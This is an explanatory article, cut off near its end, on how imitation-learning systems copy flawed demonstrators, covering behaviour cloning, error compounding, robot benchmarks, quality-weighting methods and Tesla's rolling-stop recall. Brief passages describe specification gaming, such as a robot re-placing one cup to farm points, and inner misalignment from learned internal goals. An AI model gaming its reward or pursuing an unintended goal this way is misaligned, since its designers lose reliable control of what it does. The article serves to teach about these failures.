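# Outer alignment failures in imitation learning from imperfect demonstrations

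## How a system can copy its teachers well and still do the wrong thing

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from records of someone else doing it. Training adjusts the system until it does much the same as people did in various recorded situations, without rewarding it for doing the task well. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) treats Dean Pomerleau's driving experiments of the late 1980s as the seminal work in the field. They already used the full method. Pomerleau drove a vehicle, stored pairs of camera images and steering angles, and trained a small neural network to predict the angle from the image. Robot arms, self-driving cars and chatbots now learn partly in the same way.

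The people a system learns from don't always do what its designers want. Suppose a company wants a robot arm to put washed cups on a drying rack upside down, so that they drain. It records its kitchen staff doing the job for a month, but they put one cup in ten the right way up, and water collects in it. A robot that copies the staff perfectly will also leave water in one cup in ten, and by the standard of its training, this will not be a mistake.

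The month of recordings consists of *demonstrations*, which are sequences of situations together with the action someone took in each. Training turns them into a *policy*, a rule (usually a neural network) that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The simplest training method is *behaviour cloning*, which treats imitation as an ordinary prediction problem and trains the policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each situation.

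Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that next-token prediction in language models is a special case of behaviour cloning. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers often take a model that has already learned from general text and train it further on prompts with written answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Each prompt with its answer is a demonstration.

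### What the cloning objective favours

Write π(a | s) for the probability that a policy π gives to action a in situation s. Behaviour cloning looks for the policy that maximises

average of log π(a | s) over all recorded pairs (s, a).

The logarithm is zero when the policy was certain of the demonstrator's action, and it falls without limit as the probability the policy gave that action approaches zero. Training therefore heavily penalizes a policy for ruling out anything the demonstrators did.

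In the kitchen, let q be the probability that the robot puts a cup upside down. Its average score is 0.9 log q + 0.1 log(1 − q). With q = 0.9, the staff's rate, the score is about −0.33. A more careful robot with q = 0.99 gets −0.47. A robot that never makes the mistake, with q = 1, gets minus infinity. So the objective ranks the three robots in reverse order of usefulness.

The general case works the same way. If the demonstrators choose action a with probability p(a) in some situation, then with unlimited data the policy's score there is the sum of p(a) log π(a) over all actions. This sum equals minus the entropy of p, minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to π. The policy can't change the entropy. The divergence measures the mismatch between the two distributions, and it is never negative and is zero only when they are identical. The best-scoring policy is therefore p, including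 the demonstrators' slips. If many people supplied the recordings, p blends all their habits.

This holds when the learner has the same inputs as the demonstrators and can represent their policy. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, describe cloning with this objective as a maximum likelihood estimate of the demonstrator's distribution over whole sequences of situations and actions. They prove that the squared distance between the learned distribution and the demonstrator's shrinks in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations. They stress that the demonstrator's policy is arbitrary and "not assumed to be optimal", so more data brings the learner closer to the demonstrator whether or not the demonstrator acts well.

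### Why people proposed it, and two kinds of alignment

The main alternative to imitation learning is reinforcement learning, in which the system tries things and receives a numerical reward for the results. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) distinguishes the two by whether a human expert judges the machine's behaviour or demonstrates the right behaviour.

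Demonstrations are often much easier to produce than handwritten rewards. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives picking up a wet cup as an example of a behaviour that is hard to specify. Most people can do it, but few could write down a formula for how firmly to hold the cup. Handwritten rewards also invite specification gaming, where a system collects the reward in a way its designers did not foresee. For example, a robot that earns a point for every cup it places on a rack could earn many points by repeatedly removing and replacing the same cup. CeSIA's *Learning from imitation*, a chapter in an AI safety textbook, says the hope for imitation was that a system trained on demonstrations would reach the goal in the way the demonstrator intended, but adds that the approach is not infallible.

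*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two alignment problems. The base objective is the criterion that training uses to choose between possible systems. The *outer alignment* problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the programmers' intended goal. Training may sometimes produce a system that itself searches for actions that score well on some internal objective. The *inner alignment* problem is to close the gap between that internal objective and the base objective.

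Their example of an inner failure is a program rewarded during training for reaching doors in a maze where all the doors are red. It may learn to head for doors or for red things, and nobody can tell which until it meets a blue door. Strictly, their definition of inner alignment covers only systems that run such an internal search. Many writers now use the term more loosely, for the match between whatever a trained system pursues and its training objective. The looser sense is the useful one for imitation learning, where it is often unclear whether the policy performs any search.

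The robot with the puddles is an outer failure. It does exactly what its objective favours, and the objective differs from what the company wanted. In imitation the objective includes the recordings as well as the formula: the same formula with more careful staff would have a different optimum. (Others define outer alignment by the objective's optimum alone, or sort such failures along quite different lines.)

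### Three gaps

"The robot does worse than we wanted" can have several causes, and it helps to keep separate accounts for them. Let J be a policy's average performance on the task the designers have in mind. The letter follows Foster and colleagues, for whom J is the total reward that a policy can expect under a reward function that the learner never observes. Four policies matter: the intended one, the demonstrators' own, the one that scores best on the training objective given the learner's inputs ("best" below), and the one that training actually produced. Start with J(intended) − J(learned), then add and subtract the two terms in the middle:

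J(intended) − J(learned) = [J(intended) − J(demonstrator)] + [J(demonstrator) − J(best)] + [J(best) − J(learned)]

The first bracket is the *demonstrator gap*, the second the *objective gap* and the third the *learning gap*. The decomposition is an arithmetic identity that holds for any four numbers. The names are labels for convenience, not standard terms in the field.

We can score the cup robot by the number of cups out of 100 that drain. The intended behaviour scores 100 and the staff score 90, so the demonstrator gap is 10. The best policy under the log-probability objective copies the staff and also scores 90, so the objective gap is zero. If the robot in service scores only 80, the learning gap is another 10.

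The middle bracket can be negative. The most basic version of behaviour cloning that Foster and colleagues describe counts how often the policy's action differs from the recorded one. The policy that scores best always takes the action the staff take most often. If the staff are careful, the robot puts every cup upside down and does better than its teachers. But if they get most cups wrong, the same objective makes the robot do worse than they do.

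| Cups the staff get wrong, per 100 | Training objective | Staff's score | Best policy's score | Demonstrator gap | Objective gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | log-probability | 90 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | count of mismatches | 90 | 100 | 10 | −10 |
| 60 | log-probability | 40 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| 60 | count of mismatches | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40 |

Whether a learner can outperform flawed teachers depends on its objective and on the kind of errors the teachers make. A learner that takes its teachers' most common action filters out random errors, which scatter around the right action, but reproduces systematic errors, which repeat in the same direction.

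The demonstrator and objective gaps remain even if training works perfectly, so they fall on the outer side of Hubinger and colleagues' distinction between inner and outer alignment. The learning gap can come from inner misalignment, but also from ordinary causes such as too little data or too small a network, so a large learning gap is not by itself evidence that the system is pursuing a goal of its own. The accounts are also only as good as J, so the company will miss all of this if it never checks the rack for puddles.

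### Steering at the tree

An objective gap can exist even when every demonstrator performs flawlessly. Suppose a tree stands in the middle of a track. Half the drivers steer left of it, recorded as −1, and half steer right, recorded as +1. Nobody hits the tree, so the demonstrator gap is zero. A policy is then trained to output a single steering value x that minimises the average squared difference from what the drivers did. That average is ½(x + 1)² + ½(x − 1)², or x² + 1, which is smallest at x = 0, straight at the tree. The error there is 1, whereas steering left or right as the drivers did gives an error of 2.

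This is a standard teaching example, and *Imitation Learning*, a set of Stanford course notes, includes a version with left and right turns. The problem arises because squared error is lowest at the average of the demonstrated actions, and the average of two good actions may be an action that nobody took. Gao and colleagues give the example of a cup that one person picks up by the handle and another by the rim.

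Maximising log-probability avoids the crash if the policy can represent two separate choices. The policy then puts half its probability on each side of the tree and passes it as the drivers did. If the policy can output only a bell curve of fixed width around one value, maximising log-probability is equivalent to minimising squared error, so it no longer prevents the crash.

The evidence that averaging causes failures on real robots is mixed. Gao and colleagues cite an insertion task with a tolerance of one millimetre, on which a method that can represent several good actions succeeded 83.3% of the time and squared-error training 6.7%. But *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt that averaging explains such gaps. It compared squared-error policies with generative ones, which sample an action from a learned distribution, on 28 common robot benchmarks,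 using the same network designs for both. The generative policies won by more than 5% on only a handful of tasks, all of which demand high precision, as the one-millimetre insertion does.

Pan and colleagues also looked directly for a split in the policy's actions, using situations that ought to produce one, such as a T-shaped block that the robot can push round from either side. The sampled actions formed a single cluster. Replacing the sampled action with the average of 64 samples lowered success on the block task only from 0.97 to 0.95, whereas averaging should have caused a severe drop if the policy had been split between left and right. But when they regenerated the training data with a policy that always does the same thing in the same situation, the generative policies' lead shrank from 20 percentage points to 8, so variety among the human demonstrations may still account for part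 of that lead.

The hazard in the tree example seems real but occasional. *MARS Policy* (2026) reports that the need for several valid actions arises only at particular decision points in a robot's task. A trained network may also fail to reach the optimum of its objective. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) notes that a finite network can settle on one of the demonstrated options instead of their average. In the tree example, this learning gap would happen to cancel the objective gap.

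### Small mistakes that compound

The standard example of a learning gap is compounding error. A policy with a low error rate on recorded situations makes a small mistake, which puts it in a slightly unfamiliar situation where it is more likely to make another. Soon it is in a situation that no demonstrator encountered and that it has learned nothing about.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how much a policy's errors can compound. Suppose the policy disagrees with the demonstrator at a rate ε in the situations that the demonstrator visits, and the task lasts T steps. If errors were independent, the policy would make about Tε of them. But a first error can come at any of T steps, with probability around ε each time, and can spoil up to T steps after it. The expected number of extra mistakes can therefore reach T²ε. With an error rate of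 one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, independent errors would average a tenth of a mistake per attempt, while compounding errors could average as many as ten. The bound is tight because cloning does this badly on some tasks, though it does better on many others.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) showed this effect clearly with a racing game. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, they had a human steer a kart round a track that floats in space, and trained a simple controller to predict the steering from the screen image. The controller kept falling off the track, about three or four times a lap by Bagnell's later account. Its errors on held-out recordings were close to its training errors, so overfitting was not the cause. Recording more laps from the human did not help, because good laps are all alike and none shows how to get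 back from the edge. In the same team's tests on a Mario game, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from some distance away, so the recordings had no examples of being right up against one.

The remedy is to ask the demonstrator for corrections. In DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), the method Ross and colleagues proposed, the current policy drives and the demonstrator gives the right action for each situation the policy reaches. Those answers join the training data, a new policy learns from all the data, and the cycle repeats. After 15 rounds the kart never fell off the track. In theory the extra loss drops from T²ε to about uTε, where u is the most loss a single wrong action can add if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. When mistakes are easy to recover from, u is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to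 the task's length.

However, giving corrections takes a lot of work. In versions where control passes between person and machine, the constant switching makes the system oscillate and makes it hard to give good corrections, according to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026). In one common variant, the expert decides when to take over and when to hand back control.

Recent theory has revised the quadratic rule in both directions. Foster and colleagues show that when cloning uses the log-probability objective, error can grow only in proportion to T, even without corrections. This holds if the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, and the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy and uses one set of parameters for all steps. Under those conditions, no interactive method can do better in general. Their proof avoids the older argument's quadratic growth by comparing whole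 sequences rather than single steps.

Rohatgi and colleagues find that when the learner cannot represent the demonstrator, errors grow with the length of the task, and that any objective that adds up step-by-step losses has this problem. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that the problem can be worse for robots, whose actions are forces and angles rather than choices from a list. Their error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the demonstrator is smooth and consistent and the physical system tends to settle down by itself. In the paper's constructions, committing to several actions at a time or using more complex generative policies can avoid this, and so can demonstrations that are sufficiently spread out.

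Corrections are still useful in the newer account. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that a learner that receives corrections only needs to be able to represent how good each action is if the expert takes over afterwards. This can be much simpler than representing everything the expert does. In their experiments, a method based on this idea gained most when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

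All of these guarantees bound J(demonstrator) − J(learned), which is the objective gap plus the learning gap. They do not include the demonstrator gap. Corrections do not close that gap either, because they come from the same people as the demonstrations. For example, a staff member who thinks cups belong the right way up will correct the robot to place them that way.

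## Robots and game players taught by people of mixed skill

To see how much a teacher's skill matters, researchers need recordings from teachers whose skill they know. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) built such a collection, called robomimic, in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. Two experienced operators (labelled "better"), two adequate ones ("okay") and two beginners ("worse") steered a simulated robot arm by remote control, and each recorded 50 demonstrations per task. The collection is old by the field's standards but still in use. *RoMAN-Flow* (2026), for example, tests a new robot-learning method on three of its tasks.

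In the Can task, the arm moves a drinks can from a large bin to a smaller one. In the harder Square task, it fits a square nut over a rod. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts, averaged over three training runs, for two versions of behaviour cloning. The plain version uses only the current situation, while the other also uses a memory of recent steps.

| Recordings used | Number | Can, plain | Can, with memory | Square, plain | Square, with memory |
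|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 100 | 56.7 | 92.0 | 22.0 | 39.3 |
| Okay | 100 | 72.0 | 95.3 | 27.3 | 45.3 |
| Better | 100 | 83.3 | 99.3 | 58.7 | 66.0 |
| Worse and better | 200 | 76.0 | 100.0 | 46.7 | 73.3 |
| Okay and better | 200 | 90.7 | 100.0 | 56.7 | 74.0 |
| All six operators | 300 | 86.0 | 100.0 | 52.7 | 78.0 |
| One experienced operator | 200 | 95.3 | 100.0 | 78.7 | 84.0 |

On Square, plain cloning succeeded more than twice as often with the better operators' recordings as with those of the worse operators. Adding the beginners' 100 recordings to the experts' 100 lowered its success rate from 58.7% to 46.7%, but raised that of the version with memory from 66.0% to 73.3%. So it is hard to say in general whether poor demonstrations are worth keeping. Still, both versions did better on Square with 200 recordings from one experienced operator than with 300 from the mixed group.

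The demonstrator gap probably doesn't account for all of these differences. The weaker operators fumbled and took longer, but they completed the task in their recordings. If the designers care only about whether the nut ends up on the rod, the main problem with the beginners' demonstrations is that their hesitant, varied movements are hard to learn from, which is a learning gap. If the designers also care about speed, there is a demonstrator gap too, which success rates don't measure.

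Mandlekar and colleagues also made a test set in which half the demonstrations are deliberate failures. From each of 100 starting positions, one operator put the can in the bin once and threw it outside the bin once. An exact copy of this operator would succeed about half the time. The two versions of cloning succeeded 64% and 70% of the time, though these figures are slightly inflated because the study reports the best policy from each training run.

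Finding that best policy required repeated trials in the simulator. When the researchers chose the policy that best predicted held-out recordings, or the last policy trained, the success rate was between 10% and 100% lower. A policy that fits the demonstrators better can therefore be worse at the task.

### When copying the majority helps

Suppose a task has ten steps, each with one right action and one wrong action that ruins the attempt. If the demonstrators choose wrongly 5% of the time at each step, independently, a policy that copies them exactly completes the task with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A policy that always takes their most common action at each step succeeds every time.

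Suppose the demonstrators are perfect at nine of the ten steps, but 60% of them make the same fatal mistake at the other one. As with the kitchen staff who got most cups wrong, a policy that copies the demonstrators' actions in the same proportions succeeds 40% of the time, and one that always takes their most common action never succeeds.

Designers can often choose a point between these two policies after training, by setting the *sampling temperature* τ. The system raises each action's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities alone, and as the temperature approaches zero the system always takes the commonest action. In the ten-step task, the success rates are:

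| Temperature | Independent 5% errors | One mistake shared by 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 31% |
| 0.1 | nearly 100% | 2% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature gives the system no new information about the task. It is a bet that the majority is right.

In chess, a network that imitates players can become much stronger than they are. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the next move in records of online games, without any reward for winning. Each network learned only from players rated up to a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 networks both played at around 1500. On the usual chess rating scale, a player rated 500 points above an opponent is expected to score about 95% against them.

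This could work even if each player made the same mistakes in every game, as long as the players did not share those mistakes. Across the whole pool, one player's consistent weakness is close to random error. Suppose three players face three chess positions, and each player always goes wrong in a different one. Each player gets only two positions right, but two of the three players find the right move in every position, so a majority vote gets all three right.

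However, the effect disappears at a temperature of 1 in the simple setting that Zhang and colleagues analyse. On any fixed set of positions, an exact copy of a blend of players scores the players' average, which can't exceed the score of the best player. The effect also depends on variety, because a vote can correct little when players mostly agree. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outplay them, which the researchers attribute to a less varied set of moves.

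Robot researchers have tried the same idea. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, describe an earlier method that trains a policy to focus on the most common actions in the recordings, and note that it falls short when most of the data is not expert behaviour. In their tests, the method did best when a simulated teacher gave the ideal action most of the time and random noise otherwise (the left-hand column of the table above).

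### Telling the learner which demonstrations are good

If the majority may be wrong, the learner needs some other sign of quality. The simplest is a *confidence weight*, a number w between 0 and 1 for each recorded action. Training then maximises the average of w log π(a | s) instead of log π(a | s), so an action with weight 0 has no influence.

Take the kitchen staff who put one cup in ten the wrong way up. If right placements have weight 1 and wrong ones 0.1, the best-scoring policy gets 0.01 / 0.91, or about 1%, of cups wrong. If the staff get 60% of cups wrong, the same weights cut the policy's error rate to about 13%. Weighting can therefore produce a mostly correct policy from mostly wrong demonstrations, but only if the weights are right, and a person or some other source has to supply them.

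In *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, Cao and Sadigh (2021) weight each demonstration using two scores. Their robot learns from other robots with different bodies, some of which can make movements that it can't. To score feasibility, a network predicts which action would take the learner from each recorded situation to the next. The learner tries those actions in a simulator, and the further it drifts from the recording, the lower the score. The other score is the total reward that the demonstration earned, adjusted for its starting point, since a car that starts next to its goal would otherwise appear to be driven better than one that starts far away. The method needs the total reward for every demonstration, but not the formula for the reward. It doesn't assume that errors are random or rare, because the totals already measure how good each demonstration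 is.

Designers can get weights with less effort from a small set of demonstrations they trust. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the trusted demonstrations from the rest, and its output for each action sets that action's weight. This method assumes that good behaviour in the mixed data looks like the trusted behaviour and that bad behaviour doesn't.

In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared discriminator weighting with plain cloning of the trusted set alone on eight simulated tasks. Weighting did better on three and worse on five. It raised success at putting a lid on a box from 54.8% to 64.8%, but lowered success at moving a ball with a robot hand from 70.8% to 48.0%. When only 33% of the "trusted" set for the lid task came from the real expert, weighting scored 34.7% and plain cloning 50.0%,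 but weighting did better in a similar test on a sweeping task, by 60.7% to 53.3%.

Yang and colleagues' own method replaces the single number with a short description of how far the task has got, whether the action is a good one, and how the movement should change. It reached 80.4% success on the lid task. The descriptions come from rules written for each task, based on measurements such as the distance to the object. When the researchers shuffled the descriptions among the actions, success fell to 55.6%, about the level of plain cloning. Descriptions by o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, did no better at 55.2%, and agreed with the rules on whether an action was good only 46% of the time. A newer model might do much better, but in the version that worked best, the people who wrote the rules had already told the learner what good behaviour was.

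### Ranking instead of scoring

People often find it easier to say which of two attempts was better than to give each a score. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, use such rankings in a method called T-REX. A network assigns a reward to every moment of a demonstration, and the rewards add up to a total R. For a demonstration A and a better one B, training raises

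1 / (1 + exp(R(A) − R(B))),

which is the probability that the network gives to B being the better of the two. A policy then learns by trial and error to collect as much of this reward as it can.

T-REX learns from ranked demonstrations, in the hope that whatever makes a fair attempt better than a poor one would also make an excellent attempt better than a fair one, even if no demonstrator made an excellent one. On Atari games and simulated robots, it often more than doubled the performance of the best demonstration. It can learn from bad demonstrations, even systematically bad ones, if the rankings are mostly right and the trend from worse to better continues beyond the data. But if every demonstrator makes the same mistake, the rankings can't reveal it, because no pair of demonstrations differs in that respect.

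A follow-up, D-REX (2020), uses no human rankings. It clones the demonstrators' behaviour, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the clone's actions, and assumes that noisier behaviour is worse. This is reasonable when the demonstrators are better than chance. But suppose the kitchen staff get 60 cups in 100 wrong, while a robot that places cups at random gets only 50 wrong. Adding noise then improves the clone's behaviour, so the automatic ranking is reversed.

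### Guessing what the teacher meant to do

The weighting methods can keep or discard a recorded action, but they can't replace it with a better one. Sagheb and Losey's method, Counter-BC, can. It assumes that the recorded action is the ideal action plus an error of at most Δ.

Training begins by sampling a set of alternatives within that distance of each recorded action. These are the *counterfactual* actions, which the teacher might have meant but did not show. The loss for each recorded situation then works out as

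(uncertainty of the policy among the alternatives) − log(total probability that the policy gives to the alternatives),

where the uncertainty is the entropy of the policy's choice if it had to pick from the set. The second part keeps the policy near what the teacher did. The first rewards it for making up its mind, and any alternative will do. Because a neural network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, the policy settles on actions that vary smoothly from one situation to the next, and the jitter in the teacher's movements drops out.

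Twenty volunteers taught Counter-BC three simulated tasks and a game of air hockey with a real robot arm. The simulations also included robomimic's mixed-skill Can data. Averaged over different amounts of data, Counter-BC beat plain cloning by 10% on driving at an intersection, 39% on balancing a pole, 21% on Can and 2,370% on a racing game. The racing figure is so large mostly because plain cloning did so badly. At air hockey, where the recordings include misses and off-centre hits, Counter-BC hit the puck significantly more often than all three rival methods.

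The designers have to choose Δ. Sagheb and Losey suggest 0.2 for expert teachers and 0.5 for beginners, on a scale where the largest action has size 1, and they warn that too large a value can make the method worse than plain cloning. The method also assumes that all the teachers want the same thing. It is built for errors that make behaviour look more complicated than the teachers intended. If every teacher aims slightly to the left of the puck, the simplest policy that explains the recordings does too, so the method would not correct the error.

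### Estimating skill without labels

Another approach is to work out from the recordings alone who is skilled. An earlier method, ILEED, assumes that unskilled people act at random. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption with a method called LEOS-IL. It assumes that every demonstrator mixes one good policy and one poor policy in their own proportions. The poor policy can be as consistent as the good one.

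Let G be the distribution of situation–action pairs under the good policy and B the distribution under the poor one. If demonstrator i has skill αᵢ, that person's recordings follow

Dᵢ = αᵢG + (1 − αᵢ)B.

The method knows who recorded each pair but not G, B or any of the skill levels. It relies on the fact that skilled people record good actions more often than unskilled people do, so a guess about an action's quality is also a guess about who recorded it. Training goes through these steps:

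1. Give each demonstrator a random skill level.
2. Train a network to estimate the probability that a given pair came from the good policy. The current skill levels convert this estimate into a prediction of who recorded the pair, which the training can check.
3. Reset each demonstrator's skill to the share of their pairs that the network now rates as probably good, and return to step 2.
4. If everyone ends up with nearly the same skill, start again from new random values.
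5. Ask an expert about a few pairs, and swap "good" and "poor" throughout if the answers mostly contradict the network.
6. Train a policy by trial and error to take actions that the network rates highly, while continuing to refine the network.

Step 5 is there because the equation is symmetric. Replacing every αᵢ with 1 − αᵢ and swapping G and B leaves each Dᵢ unchanged. Two descriptions, one with the skilled and unskilled people reversed, therefore fit the recordings equally well, and more recordings don't help to tell them apart.

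Suppose Ana puts 90% of her cups upside down on the drying rack and Ben puts 20% of his that way. If cups belong upside down, Ana's skill is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.2. If they belong the right way up, Ana's skill is 0.1 and Ben's is 0.8. Anyone who knows what a drying rack is for can tell which is correct, but the recordings don't contain that knowledge. Assuming that most actions are good would also settle the question, but that again relies on the majority being right. A more general result shows that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's goals from their mistakes.

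Getting the answer takes very little work. If the network has sorted 90% of pairs correctly, one random question would mislead it 10% of the time, and the majority answer to five questions would mislead it less than 1% of the time. Pan, Lu and colleagues used five questions in their main tests and found that one worked about as well.

They tested LEOS-IL on four simulated walking and swimming robots with six demonstrators each. In one test the skill levels ran from 0.1 to 0.9, and in the other only from 0.05 to 0.15, so that nine-tenths of the data came from the poor policy. A four-legged robot scored as follows:

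| Method | Skill 0.1 to 0.9 | Skill 0.05 to 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning on everything | 1,342 | 1,473 |
| LEOS-IL | 6,085 | 5,932 |
| A standard online imitation method given only the good pairs | 5,660 | 5,542 |

The good policy itself scored 6,766 and the poor one 1,266. On the other three robots, LEOS-IL also beat every method that lacked the true labels, but in the low-skill test it scored below the method that had them. When the skill levels were widely spread, LEOS-IL estimated them with errors below 0.001 on all four robots. When they were close together, sorting was harder. On the four-legged robot, only 52% of the pairs it first marked as good were actually good, although the refinement in step 6 raised this to 98%.

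These results are impressive for a learner given so little information, but none of the demonstrators were people. The researchers saved one policy at an early and a late stage of its training and mixed pairs from the two in chosen proportions, so the data fits the method's assumptions exactly. Data from real beginners may not fit them as well, because each beginner may perform badly in a different way.

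The method also needs an estimate of how much of the data is good, because the refinement step keeps a fixed share of the pairs, choosing those rated best. Pan, Lu and colleagues set this share to the true proportion of good data. In the low-skill test, where the true proportion was 10%, setting the share to 20% reduced the four-legged robot's score from 5,932 to 1,757. Setting it too low did much less damage.

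### Learning from second attempts

People often notice their mistakes. An operator who grasps a block badly will let go and try again, and the second attempt is evidence that the first went wrong. In *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026) use this evidence in a method called ReTVL.

The method trains a *value model*, a network that estimates from recent camera images how far the task has progressed, from 0 to 1. Training usually assumes that a successful demonstration progresses steadily, so the halfway point in time has value 0.5. But this gives a fumble a higher value than the good approach just before it.

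For ReTVL, an annotator marks the moment each correction begins. Around each mark, the model learns from comparisons, using the same kind of formula as T-REX. The situations shortly before and shortly after the mark should both have a higher value than the situation at the mark. Away from the marks, ReTVL uses the usual assumption of steady progress.

The value model then supplies confidence weights for cloning. The method divides each demonstration into short stretches and measures how much the value rises during each. A stretch with an average rise gets a weight of one half, and a stretch two standard deviations or more below average gets zero. The fumble therefore has little influence, while the recovery keeps its influence. Keeping the recovery is useful because a robot needs to recover when its own small errors compound.

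Qin and colleagues tested this on four tasks with a real robot arm, with 20 attempts at each. They needed only 30 annotated demonstrations per task to train the value model.

| Task | Plain cloning | Weights from steady progress | ReTVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a spoon | 60% | 65% | 85% |
| Stack blocks | 45% | 80% | 95% |
| Fold a towel | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Open a drawer | 10% | 40% | 60% |
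| Average | 41% | 63% | 80% |

A separate check shows that the gain came from giving bad actions less weight. Actions that annotators had marked as bad received an average weight of 0.54 with the steady-progress model and 0.11 with ReTVL. The figures for individual tasks are rough because each task had only 20 attempts, but the difference is in the same direction on every task.

ReTVL assumes that progress on a task falls before a correction and rises after it. Qin and colleagues note that exploratory retries and failed corrections may not follow this pattern. A more basic limit is that the operator has to notice the mistake. An operator who wrongly believes that cups belong the right way up won't correct the placement, and the value model will count it as progress.

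### Reinforcement learning after imitation

A robot can also start from imitation and then improve by practising. Part of this plan is using rewards to learn from human recordings, and Robomimic's early results on that part were discouraging. Mandlekar and colleagues tested *offline* reinforcement learning, which uses existing recordings and a reward, in this case for completing the task, but no new practice. On Square with all six operators, two standard algorithms succeeded 14.0% and 0.7% of the time, against 78.0% for cloning with memory. Even on the test set with one success and one deliberate failure from each starting position, the same two algorithms succeeded only 44.7% and 6.0% of the time.

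Later systems have done much better, particularly when the robot gets to practise. In *A VLA That Learns From Experience*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used a method called RECAP to improve a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. RECAP combines demonstrations with the robot's own attempts and with corrections from people who take over when it goes wrong. A value model learns to predict how an attempt will turn out. The policy learns to distinguish actions that improve on this prediction from actions that don't, and in use it is instructed to produce the better ones. On some of the hardest tasks, including folding laundry and making espresso, RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

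*GR-RL* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) assumes that human demonstrations of very delicate tasks are noisy and suboptimal. It discards the parts of the demonstrations that do not contribute to progress, then lets the robot practise. The resulting robot threaded a shoelace through several eyelets in 83.3% of attempts. *RoMAN-Flow* applies the offline version to 900 of robomimic's mixed-skill recordings.

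With practice, a robot can outperform its teachers because a reward, rather than the teachers' behaviour, now defines success. Someone therefore has to specify the goal that imitation left implicit. In RECAP, a person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. An attempt loses one point for every time step, and a failed attempt also loses a large fixed number of points. Robots that practise in the real world also need a way to reset the scene between attempts, and limits on what they may do while they are still bad at the task.

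The sizes of the penalties determine how much risk the robot should take to save time. Suppose the kitchen robot loses one point per second and 100 points for each cup it places upside down. It should then accept an extra 1% risk of a wrong placement whenever this saves more than one second. If a wrong placement loses 1,000 points instead, it should accept that risk only when this saves more than ten seconds. The staff's recordings contained some balance between speed and care, perhaps a poor one, that nobody had to choose.

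The reward also leaves out anything its designers didn't think of, which makes specification gaming possible again. A robot that copied the staff wouldn't slam the cups down, because the staff didn't. A robot rewarded for speed has a reason to slam them, and the reward still counts a chipped cup as a success if it is upside down on the rack.

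## Cars that learn from drivers who break traffic rules

Most drivers routinely break some traffic rules, so a car that learns from recordings of them can pick up the same habits. The best-documented case is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while a human supervises. FSD has rolled through stop signs at two stages of its development, first because engineers had programmed it to and later, probably, because the drivers it learned from did the same.

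### A rolling stop written in code

In October 2020 Tesla added a "rolling stop" function to the test version of FSD. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists its conditions. The driver had to enable the function, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop (a junction where every road has a stop sign) at less than 5.6 mph. Every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Visibility had to be good, and there could be no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If all these conditions were met, the car went through at up to 5.6 mph. Otherwise it stopped completely.

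The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), met Tesla twice in January 2022 to discuss the function. The day after the second meeting, Tesla decided to recall 53,822 cars. The repair was a software update that switched the function off.

Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said "there were no safety issues" because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear (Insurance Journal, 2022). But Tesla acknowledged in the recall report that entering such a junction without stopping may increase the risk of a collision.

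Nobody had to investigate why the cars rolled. The function worked as its engineers intended, and what they intended was against the law.

### The same habit learned from video

In 2023 Tesla moved to a neural network trained on clips of human driving. Tesla engineer Dhaval Shroff described the idea as "like ChatGPT, but for cars" in Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, summarised in Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v12 shifts away from ‘rules-based’ approach*. The network learns to mimic what drivers did in complex situations, which is the basic idea of behaviour cloning.

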